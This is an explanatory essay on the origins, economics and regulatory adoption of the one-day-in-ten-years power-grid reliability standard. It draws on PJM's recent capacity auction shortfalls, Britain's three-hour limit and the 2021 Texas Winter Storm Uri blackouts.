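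Convenience may also help explain the choice of one day in ten years. Rocha Garrido (2022), in *Education*, a presentation for PJM, says the derivation was "mainly justified on numerical grounds", probably because of the limited computing power of the time. Until about 1954, engineers did most of these studies by hand or with desk calculators. The AIEE's binomial tables ran to six decimal places, so a daily probability of one in 3,650 would appear as 0.000274, with three significant digits, while Loane and Watchorn's one day in 88 years would appear as 0.000031, with only two. One day in ten years, which Milligan calls a "nice round number", is also easy to remember and equals an average of 0.1 days a year.

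The most likely account combines several of these. Judgment narrowed the range to between five and fifteen years, and the choice within that range had little effect on what companies built. When they needed a common number, ten was the roundest, and Watchorn had kept recommending it.

Parts of that account are guesswork, because the evidence consists almost entirely of published papers. A value in a worked example may not be the one the author's company used to plan its power plants, and the reasons managers gave one another in pool negotiations seldom reached the AIEE's journals. Billinton and Chu conclude that Watchorn "appears" to have been the first to propose one day in ten years as a reasonable criterion. He may have persuaded the industry or written down what his colleagues already did. Even the 1960 statement that the standard was generally accepted comes from its leading advocate.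 Milligan raises another possible source in a set of slides, asking "Is it from Marsh?", but then concedes, "We don't know where it came from".

Formal approval could also come well after the engineering papers. According to Rocha Garrido, PJM stakeholders did not approve the criterion until the early 1970s.

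## Whether one day in ten years is worth its cost

The engineers who settled on one-in-ten published no calculation showing it was worth the cost. Economists later did that calculation, using the rule that a planner should keep adding capacity as long as the outages it prevents would cost customers more than the capacity does. In most of their studies, a planner who followed this rule would stop well short of one-in-ten. But in the same studies, the extra cost of reaching one-in-ten was about 1 percent of customers' bills, so the standard may be too strict without being very expensive.

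### The optimal number of shortage hours

The rule uses two costs. The cost of new entry (CONE) is the yearly cost of adding one unit of generating capacity, usually a gas turbine that runs only when demand is high. The value of lost load (VOLL) is the estimated cost to customers of each megawatt-hour not supplied.

Suppose a planner adds one megawatt to a system that expects to run short for h hours a year. In each of those hours, the new megawatt supplies one megawatt-hour that customers would otherwise go without, so over the year it saves them h × VOLL. Every addition makes shortages rarer, so the next megawatt saves less, while its cost stays the same. The planner should stop when h × VOLL has fallen to CONE, which gives:

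optimal shortage hours per year = CONE ÷ VOLL

Carden and colleagues give the example of a turbine that costs $100,000 per megawatt a year. If the value of lost load (VOLL) is $20,000 per megawatt-hour, the turbine has to prevent five hours of outages a year to pay for itself, so a planner who expects it to prevent fewer shouldn't build it.

In the earlier example of identical 100 MW units, each added unit prevents much less unserved energy than the one before. If demand reaches 800 MW for one hour a day, an eleventh unit cuts expected unserved energy from about 460 megawatt-hours a year to 61, and a twelfth cuts it to 7. At $100 per kilowatt per year, each unit costs $10 million a year. That works out to about $25,000 per megawatt-hour of unserved energy prevented for the eleventh unit and about $186,000 for the twelfth. The one-in-ten standard requires the twelfth unit, but a planner with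 a VOLL of $30,000 per megawatt-hour would stop at eleven and accept about six shortage days per decade.

Great Britain's limit of 3 hours a year came directly from this formula. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) put CONE at £47.18 per kilowatt, the yearly payment a large gas turbine would need to cover its costs over 25 years, with a 7.5 percent return, if it earned nothing from selling electricity. It put VOLL at £16,950 per megawatt-hour. Dividing CONE, which is £47,180 per megawatt, by VOLL gives 2.78 hours. An earlier consultation draft gave the result as 2 hours, 47 minutes and 6 seconds, then rounded it to 3 hours because the inputs were too uncertain to justify that precision.

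They also calculated the optimum for low and high values of each input:

| VOLL (per MWh) | CONE £31.89 per kW | CONE £47.18 per kW | CONE £66.21 per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35,490 | 0.90 hours | 1.33 hours | 1.87 hours |
| £16,950 | 1.88 hours | 2.78 hours | 3.91 hours |
| £10,290 | 3.10 hours | 4.59 hours | 6.43 hours |

The largest result is seven times the smallest. Britain's neighbors had limits inside this range or a little above it: 3 hours in France, 4 in the Netherlands and 8 in Ireland.

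The UK government pointed out that most of these hours would not bring blackouts, because the operator would first use milder measures such as lowering the voltage. But officials priced every missing megawatt-hour at the full VOLL. If they had used a lower value for shortages that such measures can cover, the optimum would have been above 3 hours. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which advises the government on how much capacity to buy, still thinks the government needs to review the standard.

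### The price that one-in-ten puts on an outage

A planner can also run the formula backwards, to find how much customers would have to value electricity for a given standard to be optimal:

implied VOLL = CONE ÷ shortage hours per year

In Carden and colleagues' case study, a system that met the one-in-ten standard had an expected shortage of about 0.3 hours a year. With the same $100,000 turbine, the implied VOLL is about $333,000 per megawatt-hour, nearly 17 times the $20,000 in their illustration. At that value, a one-hour outage would cost a home drawing one kilowatt about $333.

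Most customers would barely notice the added reliability they pay for. Carden and colleagues assume that the operator disconnects about 5 percent of demand during a shortage. The average customer then loses power for about one minute a year if one-in-ten means 0.1 events a year, and about seven minutes if it means 2.4 hours a year. Both are a small fraction of the time lost to faults on local lines.

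### How researchers estimate the value of lost load

Customers don't buy reliability by the hour, so VOLL has no market price. The British figure came from a survey by the consultancy London Economics, which asked households and small businesses to choose between hypothetical outages that varied in length, time of day, time of year and the sum of money attached.

Respondents demanded more money to accept an outage than they would pay to avoid one, which is common in such surveys. London Economics attributed the gap to people's feeling that they already own a reliable supply. It recommended the higher, willingness-to-accept figures, and the government used them. Using willingness to pay would have lowered the value of lost load (VOLL) and allowed more hours of shortage.

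The average for a winter weekday peak was £10,290 per megawatt-hour for households and £35,490 for small businesses. The government weighted the two by electricity use to get £16,950, which gave households nearly three-quarters of the weight. It left out large industrial users, reasoning that they could respond to high prices or accept payment for cutting their demand.

Ontario Hydro, the province's public power company, surveyed customers in the 1970s but asked only about their direct financial losses. According to the Royal Commission on Electric Power Planning (1980), which reviewed the company's plans, households lost 12 cents for each kilowatt interrupted in a 16-hour outage, or about $7.50 per megawatt-hour. Large industrial users put the cost of a one-hour interruption at between nothing and $91 per kilowatt, or up to $91,000 per megawatt-hour. Residential and farm customers used a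 third of Ontario's electricity but accounted for only 1 percent of the losses the company projected.

Even allowing for inflation, the British household figure is hundreds of times the Ontario one. Most of that gap must come from differences in what households were asked. A family that loses power for an evening may lose almost no money and still be willing to pay a good deal to avoid another outage.

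Analysts also choose different values for different purposes. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, proposed pricing disconnections in the wholesale market at £6,000 per megawatt-hour, partly because a higher price would expose companies to too much risk. The UK government's *Capacity Market Impact Assessment* (2013) assumed £17,000 but also tested £30,000. The study for FERC used $7,500.

A single value per megawatt-hour also ignores how long an outage lasts. Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025), written for a network company in northwest England, uses VOLL only as a starting point for outages of more than 12 hours. The existing method for appraising investments largely misses how long outages affect customers. Frontier Economics' *The case for changing the GB Electricity Reliability Standard* raises a related problem with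 the three-hour limit. As Britain relies more on wind, shortages may become longer and deeper, so the same number of shortage hours could cost customers much more than it does now.

Still, these disagreements are too small for the simple formula to justify one-in-ten. The highest British average, £35,490, was worth about $55,000 in 2013, a sixth of the implied $333,000. A few industrial users may have losses as high as the implied figure once their 1970s answers are adjusted for inflation. But they can install standby generators, as many hospitals do, which is cheaper than having every customer pay for more power plants.

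### Critics since the 1970s

Utilities had little reason to do this calculation while electricity was getting cheaper. The Royal Commission on Electric Power Planning explains that each new generation of plants was larger and more efficient than the last, so a company could add capacity and still lower its average costs.

Michael Telson made one of the first attempts in *The economics of reliability for electric generation systems* (1973), a report based on his doctoral work at MIT. He concluded that generation was probably too reliable. He expected that correcting this would save only a few percent of total system costs, but he thought the savings could make a substantial difference to profits. In a 1975 economics journal article, *The Economies of Alternative Levels of Reliability for Electric Power Generation Systems*, he used macroeconomic data to put upper and lower bounds on the cost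 of unsupplied electricity. He argued, with various provisos, that utilities might reasonably relax the target to at least five days in ten years.

Ontario Hydro went further and changed its standard. In 1976 its board ordered a reassessment of its expansion plans. Analysts combined the customer surveys with simulated outages. They also used a model of the provincial economy to estimate the indirect damage when businesses lost money in outages and then cut their investment. They then looked for the reserve margin with the lowest total cost.

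The answer was about 5 percentage points below the margin that one-in-ten required. The company lowered its planned reserve from about 30 percent to 25 percent and replaced one-in-ten with a limit of 10 "system minutes" of unsupplied energy a year. That is the energy customers would lose if the whole system failed for ten minutes at peak demand. Part of the cut in reserves came from counting on voltage reductions and some help from neighboring grids.

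The commission welcomed the method but thought the result was only indicative. Customers surveyed had to give a single estimate of each loss, when a range would have been more honest. The analysts had also assumed that any extra reserve would come from 800 MW coal units. With cheaper capacity, such as gas turbines, the best margin might have been higher.

The economist James Wilson renewed the argument in *Reconsidering Resource Adequacy, Part 1* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2010). He judged one-in-ten to be perhaps ten times as strict as the benefits of the last increment of capacity could justify, and thought planners were even more cautious in practice. The formula gives roughly the same ratio, since five hours is 17 times the 0.3 hours in Carden and colleagues' case study, and Britain's 3 hours is ten times that 0.3. In Part 2, Wilson argued for letting markets and prices determine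 how much capacity companies build.

Some of the customers with the most to lose from an outage agree with him. TIEC, which represents large industrial power users in Texas, calls one-in-ten "antiquated" and wants a standard that weighs the benefit of extra reliability against its cost to customers.

### Costs that the simple formula leaves out

Carden and colleagues accept the critics' arithmetic but object that it counts only one of the turbine's benefits. Well before an operator disconnects anyone, utilities run old, inefficient oil plants and buy emergency power from their neighbors at very high prices. An extra turbine also reduces these costs.

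California's energy crisis of 2000 and 2001 is their main example. Operators cut off about 8,000 megawatt-hours of demand over six days. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, those outages cost $80 million, while estimates of the total cost of the crisis reach $50 billion. Most of the rest was the price of power that customers did receive.

The case study used emergency prices estimated from ten years of actual purchases in the region. Counting only the cost of turbines and the value of lost load, the cheapest reserve margin was 9 percent. Including emergency purchases and expensive generation raised it to 12 percent, more than halfway to the 14.5 percent required by the one-in-ten standard. With those costs included, changing the value of lost load by $5,000 per megawatt-hour moved the cheapest margin by only about half a percentage point, so the long-disputed value of an outage mattered less in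 that system than the price of emergency power.

But a high price for emergency power is only partly a loss to society. The buyer's customers pay it and the seller's owners receive it, and it may include a markup that sellers can charge only because the buyer is desperate. Whether planners should count the full price depends on whose costs they are trying to minimize.

In a study for FERC by the same two consulting firms as the 2011 case study (Brattle and Astrape), Pfeifenberger and colleagues report that the cheapest margin was 10.3 percent for a hypothetical region's own customers and 7.9 percent for society as a whole, compared with 15.2 percent for one-in-ten. When they modeled the region with no neighbors to buy emergency power from, the cheapest margin was 16.5 percent for both groups, still below the 18.5 percent needed for one-in-ten.

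The simple formula would also have been a poor guide in the FERC study. With a CONE of $120 per kilowatt and a VOLL of $7,500, it allows 16 hours of shortage a year. But even the lower optimum of 7.9 percent was close to the 8.2 percent that would hold shortages to 2.4 hours a year. So Carden and colleagues are right that the usual criticism exaggerates how far planners should relax the standard. They haven't shown that one-in-ten is optimal, because their own figure of 12 percent also falls short of that standard.

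Texas regulators commissioned the most detailed test, again from Brattle and Astrape. *Estimating the Economically Optimal Reserve Margin in ERCOT* (Newell, Spees et al., 2014) simulated 7,500 years of the Texas grid at each reserve margin, including outages, demand response, emergency generation and shortages of standby reserves. Total cost was lowest at a margin of 10.2 percent, while meeting the one-in-ten standard required 14.1 percent. In sensitivity tests that varied the weather, forecast error, type of plant and energy prices, the optimum ranged from 9.3 to 11.5 percent and the one-in-ten margin from 12.6 to 16.1 percent.

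Telson's answer is broadly consistent with these results. The simulated grid had 0.33 shortage events a year at a margin of 11.5 percent and about 0.7 at 9.6 percent. The optimal margin of 10.2 percent lies between those two, so it implies between three and seven events in ten years. Telson had suggested at least five days in ten years, four decades earlier and with much cruder tools.

### Paying extra to avoid the worst years

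All of these optima minimize average cost, which is a reasonable aim for someone who doesn't mind an occasional terrible year. The best argument for a higher margin is that most customers and politicians want to avoid such years.

In Carden and colleagues' case study, shortage-related costs averaged $240 million a year with a 12 percent reserve margin, not counting the turbines. The worst simulated year cost $8.3 billion, enough to raise customers' bills by half. With a 15 percent margin, the worst year cost $4.0 billion. Costs had a 1 percent chance of exceeding $1.3 billion at the 12 percent margin and $359 million at the 15 percent margin. The additional turbines cost about $110 million a year, which would add less than 1 percent to rates.

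To turn this into a target, Carden and colleagues borrowed a rule from insurers, who often set premiums high enough to be 95 percent confident of covering their costs. They replaced the average cost at each margin with the 95th-percentile cost and again looked for the margin with the lowest cost. The optimal margin rose from 12 to 15 percent, slightly above the margin needed to meet the one-in-ten standard.

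They admit that any such adjustment is subjective. In nine years out of ten, shortage-related costs were low at every margin from 11 to 18 percent, so a planner who used the 90th percentile would probably have found a lower optimal margin. Choosing the percentile is a judgment about how much risk to accept, much like choosing ten years.

Customers can also protect themselves from high prices by buying power at prices fixed in advance, which requires no new power plants. In the Texas study, raising the margin from the 11.5 percent that the market would support to 14.1 percent cut customers' average costs in the most expensive tenth of years from $53.6 billion to $45.7 billion. If customers bought 80 percent of their power at fixed prices, those costs were slightly lower, at $44.7 billion, even with the 11.5 percent margin. Contracts don't prevent outages, though, and combining them with the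 higher margin reduced costs further, to $41.5 billion.

The insurance argument also doesn't support the same target everywhere. Carden and colleagues compare systems that all meet one-in-ten but face very different costs. The target may be too strict for a small system with weak connections to its neighbors, because the 23 percent margin it needs leaves it with little exposure to high prices. It may be too loose for a large system that depends heavily on imports and on plants that can't always run at full output, because that system needs only an 18 percent margin and remains much more exposed.

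All this is less pressing because the total cost changes little across a wide range of margins. In Texas, raising the margin from 10.2 to 14.1 percent would add about $100 million a year to system costs of more than $35 billion, or roughly 0.3 percent. Building more plants costs money but saves on fuel, emergency purchases and outages. The Brattle Group's *Report by Brattle Economists Reveals Significant Variations in Resource Adequacy Requirements* describes the same pattern in the FERC study.

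Customers' bills would rise by more than system costs, because a mandatory margin also changes what generators earn. Newell and colleagues estimate that, compared with the 11.5 percent margin the market would support, one-in-ten would require about $3.2 billion a year in payments for capacity but save $2.8 billion on energy. The net increase of $400 million is about 1 percent of bills. Based on their rounded figures, one-in-ten would prevent about 1,000 megawatt-hours of outages a year, so customers would pay very roughly $400,000 per megawatt-hour. That is close to the $333,000 from the simple formula, but this price also covers protection from expensive years.

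Building too little capacity can cost much more than building too much. Ontario Hydro projected that generation shortages in 1990 would cost its customers about $80,000 with a 28 percent reserve and $34.6 million with a 23 percent reserve. A planner who is unsure of the optimal reserve therefore has good reason to aim somewhat above the best estimate. But this supports only a modest safety margin, and Ontario Hydro still chose to plan for less reserve than one day in ten years required.

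Planners and regulators have their own reasons to set high reliability targets. Wilson observes that they have to answer for any outage, while consumers suffer the outages and also pay for the capacity. Few customers would notice an extra 1 percent on their bills or know which official to blame for it, but every customer would notice a rolling blackout.

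## How regulators adopted and enforced the number

For decades one-in-ten had no legal force in most of the United States. Planners used it because other planners did, and regulators later cited that common use as a reason to accept it. Five of the eight eastern regional reliability councils in a NERC survey used it in 2003 and 2004. In 2008, FERC let the operator now called MISO adopt one-in-ten, calling it reasonable and consistent with the industry standard. In Order 747, FERC (2011) cited both the survey and its 2008 decision when it made a yearly one-in-ten calculation compulsory in part of the country.

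### What Order 747 required

The order approved a standard written by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional organizations that enforce NERC's rules. Its territory covered all or part of 14 states and the District of Columbia. Each year, four planning organizations there, including PJM and MISO, had to calculate the reserve margin that would bring expected shortages down to 0.1 days a year. They had to do this for the coming year and at least two later years, one of them six to ten years ahead. They also had to explain why they had included or omitted each of eight influences on supply, such as fuel deliveries, extreme weather and outages with a common cause.

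A planner could violate this standard by failing to do the analysis, but not by having too little capacity. As first approved, the standard didn't require planners to identify the gap between the reserves they needed and the reserves they expected to have. FERC had suggested that ReliabilityFirst consider adding that step at its next review.

FERC could not have gone much further, because the 2005 law bars it from ordering anyone to build power plants and from enforcing adequacy standards. The national association of state utility commissions and Ohio's commission argued that FERC lacked the power even to require the calculation. They said Congress had authorized rules against cascading failures, which are different from orderly disconnections of customers during a shortage. Ohio added that no planner would use one target to study the system and another to buy capacity, so the target would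 in effect determine how much companies built.

FERC replied that a system short of capacity is less able to absorb the sudden loss of a generator or a line, so poor adequacy can lead to cascading outages. It also said that states could use the results, add cost considerations to them, or choose a different target.

### A reasonable number, though perhaps not the best

Other objections concerned the number itself. By then the economic critics had published their calculations, and Wilson and Carden both sent comments to FERC. Ohio's commission called one-in-ten outdated and said it might discourage programs in which customers cut their use when prices rise. It also pointed out that nobody had shown that the resulting reserve margin reasonably balanced the cost of capacity against the value of avoiding shortages. Several critics asked FERC to hold a technical conference where state regulators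 and economists could discuss the criterion.

In FERC's summary, ReliabilityFirst called the demand for such proof "unreasonable, burdensome and unnecessary". It wanted every part of its region, including the states that had deregulated their electricity markets, to measure adequacy the same way. It accepted that somebody might find a better criterion later, but said this didn't make the present one unreasonable. The only stakeholder that had voted against the standard wanted a standard for the whole continent.

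FERC sided with ReliabilityFirst. By law it had to decide whether the standard was "just and reasonable", free of undue discrimination and in the public interest. It wrote that it did not need to find one-in-ten the most effective or economically efficient measure, and it did not dispute that a better one might exist. It reasoned that a "well-established and common criterion" would make studies consistent and easy to understand, which was the purpose of the standard. FERC declined to hold the conference, saying the critics could raise technical questions in ReliabilityFirst's own process. It also denied that it was making one-in-ten the only acceptable measure.

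This reasoning relied partly on how little the standard required. FERC rejected Ohio's complaint about costs because, it said, the analysis didn't require anyone to buy capacity. That is a fair defense of requiring a calculation, but PJM was already using one-in-ten to determine how much capacity customers paid for, and the argument is a poor defense of that use. In a 2003 document that FERC cited, PJM called one-in-ten the basis for its required reserve margin.

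FERC's remaining arguments were consistency, experience and the possibility of revision. Consistency helps because a regulator can't easily compare regions that plan to different targets. But a target of one day in seven years would have provided the same benefit if everyone had used it. Even a shared target doesn't make regions fully comparable, because planners can meet it with very different assumptions. Requiring them to document those assumptions at least lets outsiders see the differences.

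NERC told FERC that one-in-ten had provided enough capacity "even under extreme conditions". A good record can show that a target isn't far too loose, but critics said this one was too strict, and a system with too many power plants would also have a good record.

Anyone could propose a change to the standard, which ReliabilityFirst had to review at least every five years. Ohio complained that state commissions and economists had played little part in writing it, and FERC answered that the process had been open to them. In practice, this meant that critics had to persuade the industry to replace the number, while its supporters never had to show that it was right.

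### How the number becomes an obligation

One-in-ten has financial consequences once a body with power over capacity purchases adopts it. State commissions can adopt it when they decide which power plants a utility may charge its customers for, and Texas has written its own version into a state rule. PJM applies it through a capacity market, in which it pays companies to have generation or demand cuts available in a future year. FERC can't order a plant to be built, but under its separate powers over wholesale markets, it can approve rules that make customers pay for a set amount of capacity.

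Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, a presentation to PJM's members, gives the figures for the year beginning in June 2027. PJM's one-in-ten study called for a reserve margin of 20 percent, and the forecast peak was 164,579 MW. PJM then discounted the total, because plants can't always produce their full output when the grid most needs it:

requirement = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × discount factor

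164,579 × 1.20 × 0.772 ≈ 152,400 MW

The requirement is lower than the forecast peak only because PJM counts each plant at its discounted value. At full output, the same plants would produce about 197,000 MW. Some utilities arrange their own supply, and PJM buys the rest at auction.

The requirement was 6,295 MW higher than the previous year's. About three-quarters of the increase came from the higher demand forecast, and the rest from a larger reserve margin and a slightly different discount. So the requirement depends heavily on the forecast, even when the reliability target stays the same.

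### What happened when PJM missed the target

PJM (2025) reported that the July 2025 auction for 2026/27 secured just 139 MW more than the requirement. The next auction, in December, fell 6,623 MW short, the first shortfall since the market began in 2007. PJM (2025) put that auction's total cost at $16.4 billion. PJM (2026) later announced a slightly larger shortfall for 2028/29.

| Delivery year | Auction held | Price per MW per day | Capacity compared with requirement |
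|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | 139 MW above |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | 6,623 MW below |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325 | 6,831 MW below |

All three prices were at a cap that FERC had approved. The cap directly explains little of the December shortfall, because companies offered only about 810 MW at prices above it. If PJM had accepted every offer, it would still have been about 5,800 MW short. But PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) notes that a price cap can also reduce investment, which leaves less capacity to offer.

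The December auction left PJM with a reserve margin of 14.8 percent instead of 20. (PJM later gave slightly different figures, a shortfall of 6,517 MW and a margin of 14.4 percent.) According to the American Public Power Association, PJM said this did not necessarily mean it would be unable to serve customers reliably. That is true, since a grid can miss the one-in-ten target and still work, but the added risk may be substantial. PJM was about 4 percent below its requirement, and on Preston's test system a gap of that size would raise expected shortages from 0.1 to about 0.6 days a year. This is only a rough indication, because PJM's system is much larger and has different weather.

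PJM did not violate any federal reliability standard by missing the requirement. It investigated the causes and looked for other ways to close the gap. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) lists new rules for cutting off large users in emergencies, a special "backstop" purchase of capacity, and changes to how new plants connect to the grid. An analyst quoted in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) said the current system was failing to bring in new capacity and warned of "an intervention doom loop".

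The backstop purchase soon led to a dispute over who should pay. Data centers were driving most of the growth in demand, and PJM wanted to charge the cost of the new capacity to large users like them. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that when PJM filed the plan in August 2026, it said success would depend on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts. FERC accepted most of the plan in late September but objected to how it divided the costs. PJM had planned to start taking offers the next day, so it had to postpone. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), the purchase should now begin on March 1, 2027, after PJM recalculates the shortfall.

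Most of that shortfall may disappear before PJM buys anything. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could shrink from about 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW. Cutting the requirement by about 4 percent would be enough to shrink the purchase that much. If the new forecasts are right, PJM was much closer to one-in-ten than the auction suggested, but if they are too low, PJM will appear to meet the target while running a much higher risk.

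### Britain's written limit and its actual one

PJM has failed to meet its strict target, while Britain buys much more capacity than its looser, cost-based target requires. Britain's limit of 3 hours of expected shortages a year has been in law since 2014. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025) found that the government had been buying enough capacity to bring expected shortages "substantially" below that limit. In 2026, the panel wrote that the "revealed preferences" of ministers and the grid operator had been for greater security ever since the limit took effect.

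The gap is large:

- For winter 2025/26, the operator recommended buying 6.8 GW in the final auction, held a year ahead to top up earlier purchases. This corresponded to about 0.1 shortage hours a year, according to the Panel of Technical Experts (2024), who worried that the target might look increasingly risk averse.
- For the same winter, NESO's *Winter Outlook 2025–26*, from the same operator under its new name, later put the expected shortage below 0.1 hours, with a margin of 6.1 GW.
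- For the 2030s, NESO has modeled several possible mixes of power plants, with expected shortages of 0.14 to 0.26 hours a year.

These figures are between a tenth and a thirtieth of the legal limit. They are close to the 0.23 hours a year that one-in-ten implied in the Texas study, even though the British count includes hours when emergency measures prevent any outage.

Much of the gap comes from the way NESO chooses its targets. It considers a range of scenarios, such as a cold winter or several plants failing to open on time. For each amount of capacity it might buy, it calculates the "regret" in every scenario, meaning the extra cost compared with the best choice for that scenario. It then picks the amount whose worst regret is smallest. On the government's figures, an unneeded gigawatt costs about £47 million a year, while each hour of a one-gigawatt shortage costs about £17 million.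 A scenario with many such hours soon has the largest regret, so NESO buys enough capacity to limit the cost of shortages in that scenario. If events turn out as NESO expects, shortages total much less than 3 hours a year.

In 2025 NESO's method produced a lower capacity recommendation than in the past, so NESO added 0.4 GW, which it called a risk premium. It did the same in 2026. The Panel of Technical Experts supported both additions because they kept the level of risk in line with ministers' earlier decisions. The panel has no authority to say what the standard should be, so it judges each target by its consistency with previous ones. Although Britain has a written standard based on a published calculation, targets are again being justified by past practice, as they were in the 1950s.

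The panel also sees an incentive to buy too much capacity, since a blackout would do some damage to NESO's reputation but NESO pays nothing for the excess. The panel has no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited this position, and three reviews have described the government's purchases as cost-effective.

That is hard to reconcile with the government's estimate of what an outage costs. At 0.1 shortage hours a year, the formula behind the three-hour limit implies that customers value electricity at about £472,000 per megawatt-hour, 28 times the £16,950 the government used. The true ratio is probably lower, because the 0.1-hour figure excludes the bad scenarios the extra capacity is meant to cover. Still, the government either values reliability far more than its survey suggested or is buying too much capacity.

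The panel asked the government in 2025 to consider bringing the written standard into line with its actual decisions, and repeated the request in 2026. The two can differ because the law only requires ministers to "take into account" the three-hour limit. In February 2026, the energy department raised the final target for the following winter from 5.8 to 6.3 GW (DESNZ, 2026). In July, the energy minister accepted NESO's latest recommendations, including the second risk premium. The letter announcing the decision, *Security of Electricity Supply* (Shanks, 2026), confirms that the minister had taken the limit into account.

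## Why the target missed severe and correlated failures

PJM's limit of 0.1 shortage days a year and Britain's limit of 3 shortage hours both apply to averages, so a planner can meet either and still leave customers exposed to a severe outage. The traditional calculation also underestimates how likely such an outage is, because it treats power plant breakdowns as unrelated. Texas ran into both problems in February 2021. Three years later, its regulator adopted a standard that limits the length and size of shortages as well as their frequency.

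### What a count of shortages leaves out

Texas Industrial Energy Consumers (TIEC, 2023), a group of large power users, illustrated the first problem to state regulators. A limit of 0.1 events a year would allow one outage per decade as large as the one in 2021, but not two ten-minute outages per decade that each affected ten customers.

Counting days instead of events helps a little. A four-day shortage then counts four times as much as a one-hour shortage, although it lasts up to 96 times as long.

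Harm can also grow faster than the number of hours of outage. Most households can manage an hour without heating, but four days without it in freezing weather can kill people. Large shortages are harder to manage, too. An operator can easily rotate outages of a few hundred megawatts, but when it has to cut a quarter of demand, it may not have enough other circuits to rotate the outages among.

### When plants fail together

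In a common-cause failure, several components fail for one reason, such as extreme cold. The twelve-unit system from the earlier example shows how much this can matter. Its LOLE is 0.07 days a year if each 100 MW unit is out 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. Suppose that every day also brings a one-in-a-thousand chance that cold disables half the fleet. That leaves at most 600 MW to serve a peak of 800 MW, so a shortage is certain:

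LOLE = 365 × (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.000184) ≈ 0.43 days a year

The chance of a shortage on a day without the cold event is 0.000184. The cold event adds more than five times as much risk as all the ordinary breakdowns combined. In the next table, the fleet grows by two units at a time so that half of it is always a whole number of units.

| Units | Reserve margin | LOLE, independent breakdowns only | LOLE with the cold event |
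|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 14 | 75% | 0.0007 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 100% | under 0.0001 | 0.12 |
| 18 | 125% | under 0.0001 | 0.03 |

Two extra units cut the risk by a factor of almost a hundred when breakdowns are independent, but by only 15 percent with the cold event, because the seven surviving units still can't serve 800 MW. The system needs eighteen units to meet the target again. Protecting the existing plants would be far more effective. If the same cold disabled three of the twelve units instead of six, LOLE would be 0.09, and the planner wouldn't need any new units.

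The cold event would barely show in each unit's breakdown record. If every unit is equally likely to be in the disabled half, each unit's outage rate rises from 5 percent to about 5.05 percent. A planner who used 5.05 percent in the traditional calculation would still get an LOLE of 0.07, about a sixth of the true figure. To estimate the rest of the risk, the planner has to know which plants were out at the same time, and why.

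### Winter Storm Uri

On the evening of February 14, 2021, as an Arctic front moved through Texas, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. According to NERC and FERC's official inquiry, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States*, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered utilities to disconnect the first 1,000 MW of load at 1:20 a.m. Plants kept failing and the grid's frequency kept falling. At one point operators had nine minutes to prevent another 17,000 MW of generators from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid.

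They prevented it by disconnecting more customers. Load shedding peaked at 20,000 MW that evening and lasted nearly three days. For more than two of those days, an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable, equal to nearly half the record winter demand.

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages, including hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. Utility Dive later reported 246 deaths. Broken pipes and low water pressure left more than 14 million people under orders to boil their water.

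Most of the plant failures had shared causes. Across Texas and neighboring states, 1,045 generating units had 4,124 outages, partial outages or failed starts. Freezing caused 44 percent of these and fuel problems 31 percent. Mechanical or electrical faults caused another 21 percent, and these also became more common as the temperature dropped. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) found that every type of plant was affected, including coal, nuclear, wind and solar.

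The gas and electricity systems also made each other's problems worse. Gas wells froze or lost power, and production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half its January average. Emergency measures caused some of these power losses. King and colleagues found that 67 sites in the fuel supply chain for power plants had enrolled in a program that cuts off volunteers' electricity in an emergency.

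ERCOT could get little help from its neighbors because its few connections to other grids can carry only slightly more than 1,000 MW. MISO, which was also short of power in its southern region, imported nearly 13,000 MW from the east, where the weather was milder.

The danger was well known. NERC and FERC counted Uri as the fourth cold-weather event in ten years to threaten the grid, though the earlier ones were much smaller and did not all center on Texas. (The invented cold event in the twelve-unit example would happen about as often, 3.65 times a decade.) After a similar event in 2011, investigators recommended that plants prepare for winter. Ten years later, 26 generating units in ERCOT still had no winter preparation plan. Plants that had prepared were often less ready than their owners believed, and 81 percent of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated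 design limit.

### What planners had assumed

Texas had entered the winter with plenty of capacity by the usual measure, the reserve margin. NERC's *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020) projected 82,284 MW of resources and a peak demand of 54,935 MW after voluntary cuts, a margin of about 50 percent.

That peak was a forecast for a typical winter. ERCOT also studied extreme scenarios, but King and colleagues found that demand during the storm exceeded the highest scenario by about 9,600 MW, or 14 percent. Even so, ERCOT's error in forecasting demand was smaller than its error in forecasting supply. S&P Global (2021) put peak demand during the storm at 76,800 MW, which the expected 82,284 MW of supply would have covered if the plants had worked.

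Independent breakdowns can't explain losses on this scale, and a planner who assumed plants fail independently would have treated Uri as impossible. Suppose the fleet had consisted of 82 units of 1,000 MW, each out 5 percent of the time. The chance of losing 34 or more of them at once on any given day would be less than one in a billion trillion. Most real plants are smaller, which would make the chance even lower.

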